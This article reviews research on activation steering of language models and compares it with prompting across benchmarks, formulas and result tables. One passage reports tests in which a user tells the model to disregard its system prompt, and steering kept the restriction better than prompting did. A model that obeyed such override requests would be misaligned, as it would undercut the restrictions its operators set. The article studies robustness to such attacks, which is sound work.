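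The robustness verdicts are misleading. In all eight combinations, the worst result came from questions in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these questions, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. The models probably could not read the questions, with or without steering. Gemma-7B passed because its score started at only 0.58, so 0.48 was still 83% of the original.

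Ordinary changes in a prompt's wording can weaken steering without removing it. Adding a role to the prompt or labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B lowered the refusal scores by at most 8% and the hallucination scores by up to 18%.

Multiple-choice results don't always carry over to written answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), vectors for refusal strongly changed the choice between A and B but did not increase refusal in free text. Vectors for sycophancy increased sycophancy in free text but did not strongly change the choice between A and B. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that sycophancy in free text followed the steering direction and refusal did not. Hallucination rose slightly in both steering directions.

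According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a steering vector that helps on average often has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

### Is a broad style easier to set than a topic?

The two broad studies do not show how reliably topics can be steered. Xu and colleagues did not test topics, and their most specific level asks for an exact phrase rather than a subject. Bas and Novak's public figures combine a manner of speaking with biographical knowledge. Fan and colleagues did include topics, such as mentioning machine learning, but grouped them with personas.

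The best support comes from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026). Its method removes directions from a steering vector if other targets also vary along them. For personality, the method scored higher than a short instruction on all three models tested. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, it scored 82.4 out of 100, against 70.4 for the instruction. On AxBench, a benchmark of concepts from many subjects, the instruction scored higher, with 1.03 out of 2 against 0.84 on the same model. But many AxBench concepts are also very specific, so this comparison can't show whether topic or specificity explains the difference.

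Earlier results are mixed on whether style or topic is easier to steer. On Gemma, Ye and colleagues' vectors usually set a style more often than a subject, but vectors from the last token after an answer set a subject more often. When Dathathri and colleagues edited GPT-2's cache, topic was easier to control than sentiment. The storyteller state in *DREAMSTATE* missed its theme, but that result comes from a single passage.

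*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering for both topic and style in summaries written by 13 models. The topic score below, for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, reflects how strongly a news summary's words belong to the target topic. Sentiment is scored from −1 to 1.

| | Neutral prompt | Instruction | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
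| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | **0.25** |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | **0.79** |

Steering changed both style and topic, but their scores are on scales too different to show which changed more. At strength 5, the text became incoherent and the topic score fell. The topic task was fairly easy because each article already contained the target topic, so the model only had to emphasise it. It would be harder to make a model mention the sea when answering an unrelated question.

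Steering towards some styles changes the content more than steering towards others. Braun and colleagues found that strong steering towards a sentiment often made the model invent events to match the mood, while steering towards simpler or more complex language did this much less often. Steering towards a style that requires new content may therefore be more like steering towards a topic than changing the wording.

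Topic can also get into a style vector by accident, as restaurant food did in Konen and colleagues' experiment. Xenos and colleagues measured this by drawing about 90% of a vector's training examples from one group of topics. The score for a vector built from plain averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while their method still scored 0.543.

In Braun and colleagues' tests, steering worked better on larger models, but prompting improved even more, and the two methods ended up about equally strong. Combining them gave the most control. On Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 took a steering strength of roughly 1.5 with steering alone and 0.5 with a prompt that asked for the same sentiment. The combination still damaged the summaries at high steering strengths.

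## Head-to-head comparisons with prompting

The studies in the previous section each used their own targets and scores, so it is hard to tell whether steering is behind prompting, or by how much. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a common test to compare prompting with eleven other ways of making two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into their answers. Prompting came first overall, but several trained methods have since matched or beaten its scores.

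### How AxBench scores an answer

The benchmark has four subsets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each of the two models. The concepts are labels that language models wrote for the features of sparse autoencoders. Examples include references to rental services, elements of C++ syntax and biographical information about a person. About two-thirds concern ordinary text and the rest code or mathematics. Few are styles in the usual sense, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract properties.

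For each concept, the test works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that include the concept. The Gemma model's own answers to other requests serve as the contrast.
2. Each steering method uses these examples to compute or train a vector.
3. The model answers ten new requests with the vector at each of 14 strengths.
4. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers. Five of the requests decide which strength to use, and the other five give the score.

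For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction for the concept, sometimes with examples, and the program puts it in front of each request.

The judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although both sets of ratings have an ordinary average of 1.33. A fluent passage about the concept therefore scores 0 if it doesn't address the request.

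In one published example, the model had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and describing enjoyable experiences. When prompted, it compared nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then explained how birds' beaks adapt. The judge gave this answer scores of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. When steered with a sparse autoencoder feature, the model wrote that "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. This answer scored 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

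### The 2025 result

These are the average scores on the layer-20 subsets, which later papers have mostly used:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | **0.731** | **1.075** |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

LoReFT almost matched prompting on the smaller model. It learns a small edit to the activations of the request's tokens at four layers, without changing the model's weights, so it also steers the model through its internal state, although Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning.

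The low scores for difference-in-means are surprising because the same vectors were very good at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.946 and 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidently, a direction can separate two sets of texts without steering the model well when added to its internal state.

The choice of examples may be partly to blame. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, so the average difference also contains whatever distinguishes the two models' writing. The requests differed too. Xenos and colleagues, whose method removes directions that a target shares with other concepts, raised the score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.48 to 0.84. (They used 50 of the concepts and a different judge, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

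### Training the vector

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, trains a single vector w both to recognise a concept and to produce it. Each token's recognition score is the dot product of its activation with w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the program averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result as the steering strength at every token:

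h′ = h + (average of the k highest scores) × w

It then adjusts w to make the example answers more probable, while penalizing the scores of the remaining tokens. At test time, it replaces the average with a strength chosen for each concept.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the goal of the training. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without, and compares how probable they are while the vector is active:

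Δ = (β / n_c) × log p(answer with the concept) − (1 / n) × log p(plain answer)

Here n_c and n are the lengths in tokens of the answer with the concept and the plain answer. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the answer with the concept a much lower probability than the plain one. Training reduces the loss log(1 + e^(−Δ)). With β = 1, suppose the average log-probability per token is −2 for the answer with the concept and −1 for the plain one. Then Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two log-probabilities, Δ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. A second loss term rewards the plain answer when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. Training also varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works at different strengths.

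A RePS vector at layer 20 scored 0.606 on the 2-billion model and 0.892 on the 9-billion model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, which was tested on its own list of concepts, RePS scored 0.756 and beat the prompt's 0.698. On larger models, prompting led by more, scoring 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 for RePS. Those two tests used only 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, but they suggest that prompting benefits more than RePS from models that follow instructions better.

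Prompting can be less effective than steering when the user tells the model to disregard its system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep 20 simple properties out of the answers. On the 12-billion-parameter model, a system prompt forbidding the property scored 0.427, while a RePS vector applied in the negative direction scored 0.870. When a request invited the forbidden concept without attacking the system prompt, prompting did better (1.297 against 1.035). Steering may therefore be most useful when the user is trying to undo the style or restriction.

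In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce steering vectors. The network takes a description of the concept and the model's activations on the current request as input, so every request gets its own vector. They trained it on up to 16,000 concepts.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from training: prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Concepts from training: HyperSteer | **0.742** | **1.091** |
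| New concepts: prompt | **0.762** | **1.091** |
| New concepts: HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

The new concepts give the fairer comparison because a prompt needs no training on a concept. When HyperSteer's network did not receive the request as input, its scores on new concepts fell to 0.373 and 0.633. Much of HyperSteer's success therefore came from fitting the steering vector to the request, and a prompted model adapts to the request without an extra network.

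### Imitating a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte built their method on their finding that a prompt affects some tokens much more than others. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the changes were consistently larger at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards flattery or away from it. A fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Prompt Steering Replacement instead works out a strength for each token from that token's activation:

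h′ = h + α × s(h) × z

s(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The vector z sets the direction of the push, w and b determine its strength at this token, and α scales the whole effect. For example, let w = (1, 0), b = −1, z = (0, 1) and α = 1. An activation of (3, 1) gets a strength of 2 and becomes (3, 3). An activation of (0.5, 2) would get a strength of −0.5, which the formula raises to zero, so the activation doesn't change.

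To train z, w and b, the researchers run the same answer through the model with and without the steering prompt. They then adjust the three to minimize the average squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. One version steers a single layer, and another uses a separate z, w and b for each layer. For sycophancy in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the all-layer version matched the original prompt's activations from layer 10 onwards more closely than differently worded prompts for the same trait did.

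The table shows separately the effects of steering every layer and of varying the steering strength. All four steering methods in the table were trained to imitate the activations the prompt produces.

| AxBench, layer-20 subsets | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One layer, same strength at every token | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, strength set per token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
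| All layers, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, strength set per token | **0.871** | **1.120** |

The full method beat the prompt on both models. Most of its advantage over the single-layer versions came from steering every layer. Setting the strength separately for each token added less than 0.1, and it made no difference at a single layer of the larger model. This counts slightly against the theory behind the method, though the effect of a fixed vector can become less uniform as later layers process it. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the effect of a fixed vector added at layer 16 had begun to resemble the prompt's pattern by layer 26.

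The separate scores show how the method outperformed prompting. In this comparison, the overall scores for prompting come from the researchers' rerun and are slightly lower than the original scores.

| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.719 | **1.760** | **1.072** | 0.720 |
| 2B, all layers, per token | **1.064** | 1.427 | 1.042 | **0.871** |
| 9B, prompt | 1.055 | **1.858** | **1.132** | 1.054 |
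| 9B, all layers, per token | **1.202** | 1.743 | 1.096 | **1.120** |

On the smaller model, steered answers contained more of the concept than prompted ones but were noticeably less relevant to the request. They still had a higher harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of prompting's three average scores on that model would be about 1.04, but its actual score was 0.720 because the benchmark combines the scores for each answer before averaging. An answer without a trace of the concept therefore scores zero, however relevant it is. The small model must often have left the concept out when prompted, so a method that includes it more often can score higher overall even if its answers are less relevant.

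### Personas at equal coherence

A strong vector can raise a trait score while making the text incoherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the same level of coherence. They used a benchmark from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, which covers three undesirable traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). For each method, they searched for strengths that made its answers about as coherent as the prompted ones, then interpolated to estimate the trait score at the prompted answers' coherence. For example, suppose the prompted answers had a coherence of 87. If one strength gave a coherence of 90 and a trait score of 60, and a higher strength gave a coherence of 80 and a trait score of 90, the estimated trait score would be 69.

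| Trait score out of 100 | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, one layer, per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, all layers, same strength | **95.8** | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation, all layers, per token | 92.5 | **96.4** | **83.9** |

At this level of coherence, difference-in-means scored only a third to a half as high as the prompt. Bas and Novak found it slightly better than prompting for personality traits, but their steered answers were much less coherent than their prompted ones. They also tested different traits, so coherence may not explain the whole disagreement. The two all-layer imitation methods scored close to the prompt on the Llama models and clearly above it on Qwen, where the prompt worked less well. The single-layer version scored below the prompt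 on all three models.

### Format instructions, and using both methods together

The third benchmark used 12 types of format instruction from IFEval, such as writing without commas or answering in JSON (a data format). A program can check whether a response follows these instructions. Imitating activations worked less well here, because for several types a push in one direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect. Training the same formula to make correct answers more probable usually worked better, and the table uses that version. The steering strength was set to 1 without tuning.

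| Instructions followed | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| Steering, all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompt and steering, one layer | **89.8%** | **83.2%** | **85.5%** | **93.1%** |

Prompting beat all-layer steering on three of the four models, though the gap was large only on Gemma-2-9B. Steering did worse partly because some instructions contain a number, as in "Include two sections", and a single vector for "several sections" doesn't specify whether to write two or five. With the five instruction types that need such details excluded, all-layer steering beat prompting on every model except Gemma-2-9B.

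Combining prompting and steering gave the highest accuracy, possibly because the prompt supplies the details and the vector makes the model more likely to act on them. Coherence was 0.2 to 6.0 points lower than with the prompt alone, with the largest drop on Mistral. The combination is more useful than either method alone for someone who can edit the prompt and access the model's activations, if a small loss of coherence is acceptable.

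### Whether the contests are fair

The prompts in these tests could have been better. GPT-4o-mini wrote one for each AxBench concept, and nobody checked whether another wording worked better. Xenos and colleagues used a single short template, with wording such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." Steering usually got several attempts. The closest equivalent for prompting would be to write 14 prompts, ranging from a mild suggestion to a strict order, and keep the one that did best on the five practice requests. Some of the 14 should include examples, since these helped so much in Xu and colleagues' tests.

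Choosing the steering strength on the same requests used for scoring would also inflate steering's result. AxBench uses separate requests for the two steps. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines, the researchers generated answers to 20 requests at 20 strengths for each feature and picked the strength with the highest judged score. Prompting had nothing to tune, so they reported its average over the same 20 requests. If all 20 strengths were equally good and each average had an independent random error of 0.1, the highest-scoring strength would still look about 0.19 better than it was.

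Some of the original AxBench results probably understate how well steering works. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for several methods by how well they detected concepts, not by how well they steered. One of these methods, a vector trained only to make the example answers likely, scored 0.001 and 0.024 at layer 20. When the RePS researchers trained a vector for much the same goal, with a better search for settings and random strengths during training, it scored 0.568 and 0.788. LoRA improved in the same way, from about 0.64 on the 2-billion model in 2025 to 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a November paper that used the judged score to select the learning rates. In the same test, a "shift adapter", which learns an offset to the activations, scored 0.867. Both scores are well above that of the 2025 prompt, but nobody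 tuned the prompt with a similar search.

Most of the successful methods also depend on prompting. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers for ReFT-r1, RePS and HyperSteer after being told to include the concept. Prompt Steering Replacement depends on prompting even more directly, because it copies the activations that a prompt produces. In the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte removed prompted answers that scored badly for the trait or for coherence, then used the same judges to score the final comparison. They therefore trained the vector on the prompt's better answers but left the bad ones in when they scored the prompt itself. Outperforming the prompt is still useful, but it shows that a prompt's effect can be extracted and strengthened, not that steering can control a style nobody can describe.

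On AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training answers and the prompts and also grades the results, so a method may score higher by learning that model's interpretation of a concept. The grading instructions are also lenient. The judge must ignore grammar and logic when scoring the concept, and it grades relevance only by whether the text is on the same topic as the request. None of the three scores depends on whether the answer is correct.

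The ratings printed for one example look clearly wrong. At a high strength, ReFT-r1 answered the question about natural selection with a passage about picnics, laughter and companionship, and never mentioned evolution. It was rated 0 for the joyful concept and 2 for relevance, when the ratings should be the other way round. The preceding example has identical ratings, so this may be a copying error in the paper rather than a mistake by the judge.

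### Results from late 2026

The newest comparisons disagree on whether steering beats prompting. *MetaSteer*, from September, trains one steering system per model and reports higher overall AxBench scores than prompting on concepts that were not in its training data. HyperSteer had not outscored prompting on such concepts. A month later, Xenos and colleagues' vectors scored lower on AxBench than a short prompt on all three of their models. Their method is much simpler, as it needs no training and adds one vector at one layer.

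The same vectors also outperformed prompting on emotion and truthfulness, as they had on personality. In short writing tasks about everyday activities, they scored 89.4 out of 100 for emotion on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 76.7 for prompting. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 80.1 and 66.3. The researchers counted only settings at which fluency and relevance both stayed above 85%, so that oversteering would not inflate the results. They also had 23 people rate 296 AxBench answers, and the human ranking of five methods matched the model judge's. Prompting was not one of the five, so the ratings support the ranking of vectors but do not test whether vectors outperform prompting.

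Xenos and colleagues also tested whether control lasts through a conversation. They had Qwen3-8B express a concept over 20 turns, using either a system prompt or a vector applied at every token, and counted the replies that were both on concept and fluent. The share fell from 91% to 71% with the system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their vector. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model became stuck in repetition. The test covered only five concepts, and repeating the instruction every few turns might have improved the prompt's results. Still, the results suggest that a well-made vector can keep a model on topic for longer than an instruction given once at the start.

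## Editing only the start of a reply

Most activation steering adds a vector at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering only at the start can influence the whole reply, as a prompt can. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply, then stops. The edit can still affect later tokens through the key-value cache, as with Belitsky and colleagues' one-time cache edits.

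### Replacing a prompt token with a shift

Zhu and Zhu first asked when shifting an existing token can affect an attention head in the same way as adding a token to the prompt. The head's output is a weighted average of values:

output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each v is a token's value, and each a is its raw attention weight, e^(q·k/√d), where q is the current query, k is the token's key and d is the number of entries in a key. Adding a prompt token p adds a_p v_p to the top of the fraction and a_p to the bottom. Shifting the last existing token, t, has the same effect if its new weight and value are

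a_t′ = a_t + a_p

v_t′ = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

Token t then counts for as much as both tokens together. By the theorem, a suitable shift r exists if some direction changes how well t's key matches the query without changing t's value. One can then choose r to give t the right value and adjust r along that direction until t's weight is right too.

Suppose that t has weight 1 and value (4, 0), p has weight 3 and value (0, 4), and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of (2, 2). The shift must give t a weight of 4 and a value of (1, 3). The table also shows a later query that gives t and p equal weights, assuming that the shift still multiplies t's weight by four:

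| Query | Weights of t and p | Output with p added | Output with t shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to compute r | 1 and 3 | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| A later one | 2 and 2 | (2, 2) | (1.33, 2.67) |

The match fails for the later query because the right average of the two values has changed, while t's shifted value has not. The match would have held if the query had changed only in directions perpendicular to both the difference between the keys of p and t and the change that r makes to t's key. Each key has 128 entries, so at least 126 independent directions meet this condition.

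A longer prompt leaves fewer directions in which the query can move, because the relative weights of all the prompt's tokens must stay the same. Twenty prompt tokens and one steered token can rule out up to 21 directions, and steering more tokens adds constraints in the same way. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B. The error was very small when the query moved only in the permitted directions and grew as it moved further in the others. It also tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

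The theorem covers a single attention head in one layer. It holds the query and the other tokens' activations fixed, and leaves out normalization and position encoding. In a real model, an edit also changes the inputs to later layers, and different heads may need different shifts. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which no single shift works for both. So the theorem doesn't show that a steered model will write what a prompted one would.

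The exact shift also depends on the prompt and the request, so it cannot be reused. Prefix Steering uses difference-in-means vectors instead. Zhu and Zhu call these "highly correlated" with the exact shifts in the main text, but claim only partial alignment in the appendix. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it explains why the method works. They also cite *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), in which Diancheng Kang and colleagues steer at the level of attention, following the contributions a prompt makes there.

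### Using more strength at fewer tokens

A strong edit to one token can stand in for weaker edits to many. If attention weights stayed fixed, adding a vector to one token at strength β would change a head's output exactly as much as adding it to several tokens at strength λ when

β = λ × (total weight of the steered tokens) / (weight of the one token)

If two tokens receive a quarter and three-quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength to match the effect of steering both. With 128 equally weighted tokens, steering only the first takes 128 times the strength. In practice the match is approximate, because the steering vector also shifts the keys, which changes the attention weights.

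Zhu and Zhu compared a single edit with steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1. Among the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output between the two. But matching full steering this closely could also reproduce the harm it does. For the main tests, they therefore used 50 separate examples per target to find the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy.

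### Tests on tone, safety and answer format

The main tests used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three targets applied to the whole reply: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two applied to the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem, which had to give the answer either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each reply met its target. To measure any loss of accuracy, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for the first three targets and the mathematics problems for the two formats.

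Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, with higher accuracy, though full steering gave more control in some cases. Zhu and Zhu plot these results without a table of scores, so the exact margins are unclear. On OLMo 3 7B, they also tried reducing the steering strength gradually or adapting it at each token. These schedules sometimes gave more control than a short edit, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

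Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text works against that tendency. However, they only asked for the answer "in plain text" and never told the model to avoid the box, so a more explicit prompt might have worked better.

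The researchers also derived the format vectors from an instruction. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token with and without it, then averaged the difference over 50 problems. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement also copies a prompt's effect, but at every token.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a direct measure of coherence. The sentiment judge rejected unintelligible replies but otherwise assessed only tone, so a cheerful reply that ignored the request could pass.

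### Training a vector for four prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors specifically for the first two and last two tokens of a prompt. Bao (2026) points out in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that in a chat model these tokens are mostly fixed markers that begin and end the user's turn. The vector is therefore applied to nearly the same activations in every request, which may make it easier for a fixed edit to work.

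Earlier methods trained the vector v and then searched for a strength α, which on AxBench takes 140 sample answers per concept. Bao and colleagues trained both together. Because the edit is the product αv, the starting sizes of α and v have to balance, and if one learns faster, the other must learn proportionally more slowly. For a model with n numbers per activation, v's entries start at about 1/√n and α at about √n, each multiplied by a tuned constant. With n = 2,500, these are roughly 0.02 and 50 before tuning. Bao and colleagues tune the starting sizes and learning rates once for each layer of a model, rather than once for each concept.

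They tested the vectors on AxBench and on a short set of school mathematics problems. For the vectors in this table, they used SimPO, a training objective that compares answers with and without the concept:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AxBench score** | | | |
| Prompt | 0.698 | **1.075** | 1.060 |
| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | **0.803** | 0.905 | **1.102** |
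| **Mathematics accuracy** | | | |
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | **61.0%** | **88.6%** | **93.4%** |
| Vector at every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

The four-token vectors scored only slightly higher on AxBench than vectors applied at every token, but they preserved far more accuracy, though not as much as prompting did. Some of the lost accuracy was due to format, because a model steered towards code sometimes wrote a correct program without stating the result, which counted as wrong.

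Halving the strength of the every-token vectors raised Qwen's mathematics accuracy to 77.6%, so excessive strength caused much of their harm. But when the user told Qwen to avoid the concept, these vectors scored only 0.141 at half strength, compared with 0.925 at full strength. The four-token vectors scored 0.775 in that test, and prompting scored 0.125.

Where the vector is added also affects the result. In a smaller test with ten concepts, adding it to the whole prompt produced the target concept most strongly but lowered the overall quality of the answers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports a similar pattern for difference-in-means vectors. On Gemma, the highest usable strength was 50 for the last prompt token alone and for all output tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for all tokens, so the request itself seems to be the most sensitive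 place to steer.

The four-token edit was much weaker in small models when the prompt was long. With mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.358 out of 2 for including the concept with the four-token edit, compared with 1.424 when the vector was active at every token. On Qwen the gap was smaller (1.023 against 1.276), and the four-token edit had the higher overall score because its answers were more relevant and fluent. A written prompt scored highest overall on all three models.

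### Why a brief edit might last

Zhu and Zhu offer two possible explanations for the lasting effect. The edit may create an internal state that persists and guides later tokens, or it may change the opening words, and the model then continues from them. In their example, one edit made the model answer a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry", and a refusal followed. A model that has written "Sorry" would probably go on to refuse even without the edit.

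*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some evidence that opening words matter. A vector trained for the last layer mainly made openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Putting those words at the start of the reply recovered 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. But a last-layer vector acts directly on the choice of words, so the result may not apply to edits in earlier layers.

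Steered text can also carry a trace of the vector in its words. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of several vectors steered a text. Its accuracy was near chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. The text's activations also grew more similar to the vector that had steered it, and paraphrasing weakened this trend but did not remove it. A model that reads its own steered words may therefore partly recreate the steered state. In this study, however, the vector was active throughout the writing, not only at the start.

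Zhu and Zhu's format results are harder to explain by opening words alone. An edit at the start of a solution affected its last line, even though the first words need not show whether the answer will appear in a box. The edit may have persisted in the cache, since a transformer's cache entries do not fade as a recurrent model's starting state does, although later tokens can attend to them less. The edit may also have changed the notation in the working, which then influenced the last line.

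A lasting state, if one exists, may be little more than the added vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping every other change the vector had caused. In all 14 cases, this removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The model evidently did not turn the edit into an independent signal within the first few layers. The test used single-word tasks and followed the edit through layers, so it does not show what happens over a long reply.

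### Swapping the opening words

Replacing the opening words would help separate the two explanations. One could generate a reply with the edit and another without it, keep the first few words of each, and let the model continue from every combination of prompt and opening:

| Stored prompt | Opening words | If the words carry the effect | If the stored state carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | From the steered reply | Target appears | Target appears |
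| Edited | From the plain reply | No target | Target appears |
| Unedited | From the steered reply | Target appears | No target |
| Unedited | From the plain reply | No target | No target |

The model would have to reprocess each opening with its new prompt, because keys and values saved from the steered reply could carry the edit into the unedited condition. Using openings of 1, 5, 20 and 100 tokens would show whether the text becomes the main influence on the rest of the reply as the opening gets longer. For the format targets, each opening should end before the final answer. A mixed result is quite possible, with the words sustaining a refusal and the stored state sustaining an answer format.

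### Holding a theme through a long text

The sentiment and politeness replies in Zhu and Zhu's tests were at most 512 tokens long. The mathematics solutions could be up to 4,096 tokens long, but only the last line counted towards control. These tests show that an early edit can affect something much later, but keeping a theme present in every paragraph is harder. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer texts and on tasks that need control at several stages.

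Repeating the edit may work better for a theme. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses repeated edits to make reasoning models write less when checking their work. It adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, starting at the 256th generated token, so it edits far fewer tokens than full steering. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, it shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. But with steering at full strength on hard competition problems, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts, so spacing out the edits does not prevent oversteering.

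One could steer a story on the same schedule by adding a theme vector at the end of the prompt and again at each paragraph break. A test of whether the repetition helps would compare it with a single edit and with a written prompt. It would score the theme and coherence of each paragraph separately, because an average over the whole story could hide a theme that disappears halfway through.
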